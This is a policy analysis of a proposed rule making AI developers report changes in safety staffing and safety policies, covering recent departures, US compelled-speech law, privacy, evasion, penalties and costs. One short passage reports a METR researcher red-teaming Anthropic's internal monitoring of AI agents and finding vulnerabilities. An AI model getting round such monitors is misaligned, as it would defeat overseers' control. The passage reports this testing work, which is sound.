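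**Preparedness.** A staffing notice would have helped most clearly in this case. OpenAI did not name the executive in charge of the research leaders until 18 August, after the newspaper had reported that the team no longer existed (Constantin). The rule would have made the name public four days earlier. Critics and OpenAI could still have disagreed about whether the change was a disbandment, but they would have been arguing about the same published facts.

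The notice would not have shown whether the new arrangement worked. If nobody combined the separate findings before a release, the register might have shown that no one was responsible for doing so, but only if the regulator had thought to list that task. The draft above doesn't list it separately, so clause 2 should include it.

The public would have gained less from a notice about the head of safety, because WIRED had already reported the new reporting line and the interim successor. According to Stan, Heidecke's work covered several areas, including alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities. A notice in July listing who took over each area would have answered a question that became a public dispute in August. If Heidecke had told the company he was leaving some weeks before he told the staff, the regulator would also have known well before the press.

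The rule would not cover Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the most famous of the year, because he held none of the listed responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) recounts that he had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. NPR reports that the attack on Hugging Face contributed to his decision, so one of his reasons for leaving Anthropic was an event at OpenAI. A form about changes at Anthropic would have had no obvious place for that reason.

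Extending the rule to all researchers would create a lot of paperwork. If six companies each employed 1,000 researchers and lost 15 percent of them a year, the regulator would receive 900 notices a year, most of them about people who wanted a different job. Coxon could have sent a confidential statement under clause 8, but he had already made his views public.

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed feared that the company would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to limit what outside auditors could see (Forlini). OpenAI replied that it was still committed to outside evaluators. Under the rule, OpenAI would have had to report who had replaced Korbak as METR's contact, or that nobody had, so outsiders could have started checking that claim. The regulator would also have had a written reason for Korbak's dismissal. He says he received only an oral one.

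Korbak wrote that he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety. That is a good reason for the regulator to have another contact besides the head of safety, who may have made the decision it is asking about.

This result partly reflects how the rule was written. Clause 5 covers people who have investigated an incident or dealt with an evaluator because the dismissals showed that such people matter. Including them is sensible, since they often know the most about what went wrong, but the clause was bound to do well on the case that inspired it. Without the clause, the company would have had to report only the people in the register. A threshold of five departures would not have helped either, since a team of 40 loses three or more people by chance in 19 percent of quarters.

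The press quickly found the most important change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had removed the clause requiring it to pause, and quoted the company's explanation that competition had increased. The rule would also have required Anthropic to disclose the smaller changes, including the removal of the security staffing figure and the new timing of reports to the board.

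It would also have improved the accounts of later updates. In its May 2026 note on version 3.3, Anthropic said it had changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to more closely fit the danger it was worried about. The company published a marked-up copy, but the explanation in the note doesn't show whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach. Anthropic was clearer in its note on version 3.2, where it said that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

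A list would also help auditors. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. Outsiders could check the list, and one nonprofit, the Midas Project, already logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

### Cases outside the table

The rule would probably have worked well when Sandhini Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026. The public learned of her departure up to six weeks late and still couldn't tell whether she chaired the group that advises on releases. If she did, the rule would have required OpenAI to report who took over.

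The draft rule probably would not have covered the closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which took some weeks to become known, because the team's job was to promote the company's mission and that isn't one of the listed responsibilities. A broader list would include it, but companies would then also have to report changes in communications and policy teams that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

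The rule would also have missed the two employees' warning to OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring, because neither the warning nor the executives' reply changed anyone's responsibilities. Clause 5 applies only to a written objection to a particular release. Extending it to every written safety concern would bring in many more reports.

A company can also fill every post with capable people and still have weak safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company. He found several new vulnerabilities, according to the paper on internal deployments. A complete and accurate register would not have revealed any of them.

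## Legal limits and ways the rule could backfire

A company could challenge the draft rule in court. Its best argument would be that the rule forces it to speak, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts for companies as well as individuals. Courts would probably uphold a requirement to report that a new person took over a post on a certain date. Other parts of the draft are more vulnerable, including the duty to say whether a change makes a policy stronger or weaker.

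### Three tests for compelled speech

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that American courts judge disclosure laws by one of three tests. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Laws regulating commercial speech, roughly speech connected with a sale, face an easier test, often called Central Hudson after a 1980 case. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test is for laws requiring commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most laws that qualify for it survive.

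The lenient test comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. Ohio reprimanded him for the omission. The Court upheld the reprimand, reasoning that an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts about his services. It added that "unjustified or unduly burdensome" disclosure rules might still violate the First Amendment.

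The Supreme Court's decision in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) made this test harder to rely on. California had required some clinics that counselled pregnant women against abortion to post a notice about state services that included abortion. The Court held that the lenient test didn't apply, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. *The Demise of Zauderer* (Stenz, 2019) points out that earlier courts had mostly asked whether the required statement was true, but after *NIFLA* even an indisputable fact can fall outside the test. AI safety is less divisive than abortion, but a company could still argue that it is controversial.

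A court may strike down a disclosure law that makes a company criticise itself. In 2010 Congress required companies to report on minerals whose sale might fund armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Some had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down the requirement to make that statement, which it compared to making a company "confess blood on its hands", but left the other reporting requirements in place.

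The D.C. Circuit also held that the lenient test covers only advertising and labels at the point of sale, and a staffing notice is neither. Under the intermediate test, the SEC had to prove that its rule would reduce the harm, and it couldn't. An official who defended staffing notices as an early warning would struggle to meet that test, because even the finance research found that departures predict trouble only weakly. A better argument would be that the state needs to know who is doing the safety work, which is why aviation and nuclear regulators ask for this information. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California or New York, but it would matter a great deal for a federal rule.

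The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has been strict about laws that make companies report their opinions. A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, misinformation and four other categories. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court held that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech, but that "its opinions about and reasons for those policies" are not. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked those reporting requirements.

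A footnote in that decision could help a company challenge a staffing rule. The judges wrote that a law forcing a platform to disclose its managers' political affiliations would not be about commercial speech, even if customers cared. A company would argue that the same reasoning applies to disclosing its managers' departures. The state could reply that, unlike her politics, a safety manager's job affects whether the product is safe to sell.

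Reporting requirements can raise First Amendment problems even if the reports stay confidential. Another California law required online businesses to assess the risks their services posed to children and give the assessments to the state on request. The assessments would have stayed confidential, but the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports that the Ninth Circuit still found that the requirement "falls well short of satisfying strict First Amendment scrutiny". Even so, confidentiality can help a state show that it chose a less intrusive method.

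### The challenge to California's training data law

The first major court case over AI disclosure concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they give people "information necessary to determine whether they will use" a model (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). But he applied the intermediate test instead of the lenient one, and thought there was "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end.

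The company, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and there is no sign of a ruling yet. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad decision in its favour could endanger SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act. A lawyer at one of the groups supporting California expected the state to win, but warned that repeated requests to block such laws could leave them "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, asked the court to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

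New York may be a safer place to try a staffing rule. In August 2026 a federal judge there threw out X's challenge to a state law on disclosing content moderation policies, according to Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*. New York also falls under a different appeals court, and its new AI office could probably require a basic staffing notice without a new statute. The EU isn't subject to the First Amendment.

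A company can delay a law by suing, even if it doesn't win. After xAI sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, a federal court granted a joint motion to pause enforcement, according to HR Dive. A staffing rule should therefore state that each duty is legally separate from the others, so that a court can block one and leave the rest in force.

### Why a date is easier to defend than an explanation

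Suppose a company's head of safety resigns and the law requires the company to report that she "left on 10 July". The company can check the date in its payroll records, and people can accept the statement whatever they think about AI. A court might well treat the statement as commercial speech, since the head of safety's job affects which models the company sells. Even if the court applied intermediate scrutiny, the state could argue that it had required only the information it needed.

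The law might also require the company to explain whether safety has suffered. People inside the company may disagree about that, and the answer depends on what "safety" means. A company that believes safety has suffered would have to criticise itself in public, much like the companies in the conflict minerals case, while one that believes it hasn't would have to join a political argument on the state's terms. The Ninth Circuit would probably apply strict scrutiny to this requirement, and the state would struggle to show that it couldn't have asked for facts instead.

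Dropping the question of whether safety has suffered would also lose little, because almost every company would say no. The regulator can look at the facts and publish its own opinion.

The table applies this reasoning to the draft rule.

| What the company must report | How hard it is to defend | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Who left a post, when, and who holds it now | Easiest | No change needed |
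| Why it dismissed someone | Moderate, because the reason is a fact about a decision but people may dispute it | Tell only the regulator |
| Whether it still stands by its risk assessment | Hard, because this is an opinion about danger | Report whether it has revised the assessment and which responsible people have since left |
| Whether a policy change is stronger or weaker | Hard, because the company may have to condemn its own decision | Print the old and new commitments side by side and let others label them |
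| Whether safety has suffered | Hardest | Leave it out |

One court decision offers some support for requiring companies to give reasons. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the court applied the lenient test to an SEC rule requiring companies to explain why they were buying back shares. The court later struck the rule down on other grounds, however, and its decisions are not binding in California.

Removing the compulsory label weakens the duty on policy changes, because companies would no longer have to say whether a change makes a policy stronger or weaker. But the duty keeps most of its value, because a reader who sees "every six months" next to "at least every twelve months" can tell that the commitment is weaker. Critics of compelled speech also tend to object most to compelled opinions. Calvert (2026), in *The Right Not to Speak*, attacks California's warnings about social media because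 they make platforms express "subjective" government views. That objection hardly applies to two pieces of the company's own text.

### Privacy, defamation and employment law

Under the draft, the public already sees only the post a person holds, and the name goes only to the regulator. This does little to protect a well-known head of safety, whose name anyone can look up, but it matters for a junior employee who is the only person running a particular test. For that employee, the public notice should give the responsibility and leave out the post. The law should also exempt the register from public records requests. California's privacy law has covered employees' data since 2023, but it doesn't stop companies from complying with other laws.

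Requiring companies to report why they dismissed someone creates a risk of defamation. If a company falsely tells a regulator that a researcher leaked secrets, she may never work in the field again. In *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), New York's highest court gave brokerage firms complete immunity from defamation claims over what they write on Form U5, which they file when a broker leaves. That encourages firms to be frank, but a broker can't sue for defamation even over a deliberate lie. A safety rule should protect companies that make honest mistakes, but not companies that knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. The same standard should apply to a departing employee who accuses a manager.

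Companies and departing staff often settle employment disputes by agreeing that the company will confirm only the dates of employment. The rule should override such an agreement for disclosures to the regulator but not to the public. Company lawyers will also want to keep the stated reason for a departure vague, because a dismissed employee could use it in a retaliation case. The rule could give the company 30 days to add details, as long as the regulator keeps the first version. American courts often treat a changing explanation as evidence that the original reason was a pretext, so keeping the first version would discourage companies from inventing reasons.

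The draft rule does too little to protect health privacy. It requires notice when someone listed in the register is away for more than 20 business days, so many serious illnesses and most parental leave would trigger one. The notice should therefore include only the name of the person covering, not the reason for the absence or the expected return date, and the regulator should not publish it unless the cover lasts more than six months. The form also shouldn't offer an optional box for "health or family reasons", because if some people ticked it, officials would become suspicious of everyone who didn't.

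European data protection law would complicate a US disclosure rule. A company in the EU may process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation has to come from the law of the EU or a member state, so a California statute doesn't count. The company would need another legal basis, such as its legitimate interests, and a lawful way to send the data abroad. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, has similar rules. Fines in the EU can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

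An American rule could let a company identify European staff by job title and code number, and give a name only if the regulator had a specific reason to ask for it. The regulator should delete names after a fixed period, perhaps five years. An EU disclosure rule would provide the missing legal basis.

### Ways around the rule

No AI company has faced a rule like this, so the evidence comes from how companies behave without one and from other industries.

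A company might try to avoid reporting a departure by changing someone's title or by never appointing a head of safety. Neither would achieve much, because the register is based on the work people do rather than their titles. OpenAI left its head of Preparedness post empty when no law required it to report anything, so companies already have other reasons to leave such posts unfilled.

Disclosure rules are harder to apply when a company spreads its safety staff among product teams. If 30 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, the company has the equivalent of three full-time people but can report 30 names, and no single departure will look important. The quarterly report should therefore give working time as well as headcount, and one person should be accountable for each responsibility. A company could still spread its staff for good reasons, such as involving them earlier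 in product decisions.

A company could also try to hide a departure by keeping the person on as an "adviser". The draft, like the SEC staff's guidance on operating chiefs, is based on duties instead of titles, so the company would still have to report the change. If it kept the adviser in the register while he worked two days a month, the working-time figures would show it, and his deputy would probably mention it in an interview.

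Companies already tend to release bad news when few people are watching, and could do the same with safety notices or hide them in long routine filings. The regulator can prevent most of this by publishing all notices itself, on one page and in one format, on a date set by the rule. A company could still submit many trivial notices, as some companies did with minor cyber incidents to the SEC, but a fixed list of responsibilities makes them easier to spot.

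### Recruitment and reluctant staff

Rivals could use the public notices to find people to hire, but they would gain little, since frontier developers already hire from one another all the time. The confidential register is much more sensitive because it would show which 20 people at each company matter most to safety and who their managers are. Foreign intelligence services would want it as well as rivals, so only a few officials should have access to it.

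A company might argue that its register is a trade secret. xAI made a similar argument about its training data in the AB 2013 case, but failed to identify the secrets in enough detail, according to PPC Land. To withhold its register, a company would have to explain what a competitor could learn from it, and the trade secret argument is much weaker when no competitor will see the register.

Some people may also hesitate to take a job if their departure will be made public. Airlines, listed companies and British banks fill posts under comparable rules, and British regulators keep a public register of senior bank managers. These are well-established careers, though, and nobody seems to have tested whether AI researchers would react the same way. Many of them announce their own moves on LinkedIn or X. Those who don't are more likely to be junior, so the regulator shouldn't publish changes among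 deputies.

The more serious risk is that the rule protects weak managers. A company that wants to replace a poor head of safety would have to give a specific reason and expect questions from the regulator. It might keep him for another year, or press him to resign to avoid explaining. Huson and colleagues found that company performance improved somewhat after a change of chief executive, so discouraging replacements could be harmful. The rule limits this harm by not requiring approval for replacements, but it can't remove it. The regulator could help by treating the appointment of a stronger successor as good news.

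### Finding unreported changes

Most missed notices about staff would be easy to find. If a company's register listed one person for cyber testing in March and another in June, and the company filed no notice in between, it would have broken the rule. A company that falsified both entries would have to rely on everyone involved to stay quiet, including the person who left.

The draft also requires a company to give people a copy of what it files about them. Someone who leaves and receives no copy will know that the company probably hasn't filed, and can tell the regulator. Outside evaluators would notice if their usual contact disappeared. Officials could compare the register with job listings, staff profiles and the author lists of safety reports, which would take a few hours per company each quarter.

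Changes in testing are harder to detect than staff departures, because a company can cut testing time without anyone leaving. The regulator would need dated records from a few releases each year and would probably still depend on whistleblowers for the worst cases.

### Penalties for late and false notices

False notices are usually worse than late ones. A notice that arrives two weeks late sets the regulator back two weeks, but if a notice falsely states that an experienced deputy has taken over the biology tests, the regulator may not ask about them until something goes wrong. The exception is a notice that a company withholds until after it has released a model, because the regulator can then no longer ask questions before the release.

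Daily fines would deter carelessness but not deliberate concealment. Suppose a company thinks hiding a vacancy during a share sale is worth $5 million, and the regulator finds half of all hidden vacancies. The fine would have to exceed $10 million to make hiding it unprofitable on average. The table shows what a 90-day delay would cost at three existing or proposed rates.

| Source of the rate | Daily penalty | Cost of 90 days |
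|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, for a missing disclosure statement | $1,000 | $90,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, for a missing disclosure statement | $10,000 | $900,000 |
| California's social media law, for omissions or misstatements | Up to $15,000 | Up to $1.35 million |

A sensible system would charge about $10,000 a day for late notices and up to 3 percent of yearly revenue for knowingly hiding a change or lying about it. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the penalty for hiding or lying could reach $15 million. A senior executive should sign each quarterly register, because people read a document more carefully when their name is on it. If a company releases a model before filing a notice that was due first, the regulator should treat this as concealment unless the company can show it was an honest mistake.

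A disclosure rule with heavy penalties needs to be clear about what companies must disclose. In *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court accepted a reprimand but warned that disbarring a lawyer under such a vague disclosure rule could violate his right to due process. SpaceXAI likewise argues that AB 2013 is too vague. The largest fines should therefore apply only to duties to disclose facts such as names, dates and who approved a release. California's social media law required courts to consider whether a company had made a reasonable effort to comply, which supports giving companies time to correct honest mistakes of judgement.

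### The cost and who would pay it

The SEC once estimated that each Form 8-K filing takes about five hours. A staffing notice could take much longer because lawyers would check what it said about individuals, so 50 hours is a cautious assumption. The earlier estimate of 60 notices a year from six companies means ten per company, or 500 hours. Four quarterly reports at 40 hours each would add 160 hours, and two policy revisions at 66 hours each would add 132, for a total of about 800 hours a year. Even if outside lawyers did all of it at $1,000 an hour, it would cost $800,000, or 0.16 percent of revenue for a company just above SB 53's threshold. Building the first register would cost extra.

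The conflict minerals rule was far more expensive. The D.C. Circuit cited an estimate of $3 billion to $4 billion at the start and $207 million to $609 million a year afterwards. The SEC expected the rule to affect about 6,000 companies, so the estimated initial cost averaged roughly $500,000 to $670,000 per company. Companies had to trace metals through long chains of suppliers in other countries, whereas an AI company would report on its own staff. But a badly written safety rule could become expensive in a similar way if it required companies to track every contractor who worked on a safety test.

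The regulator might need three specialists. At an assumed $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $750,000 a year, or $125,000 for each of the six companies. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of the states' disclosure systems, so the companies would probably pay this too. Their shareholders and customers would hardly notice, but some safety staff would have less time to test models because they would be working on registers and reports.
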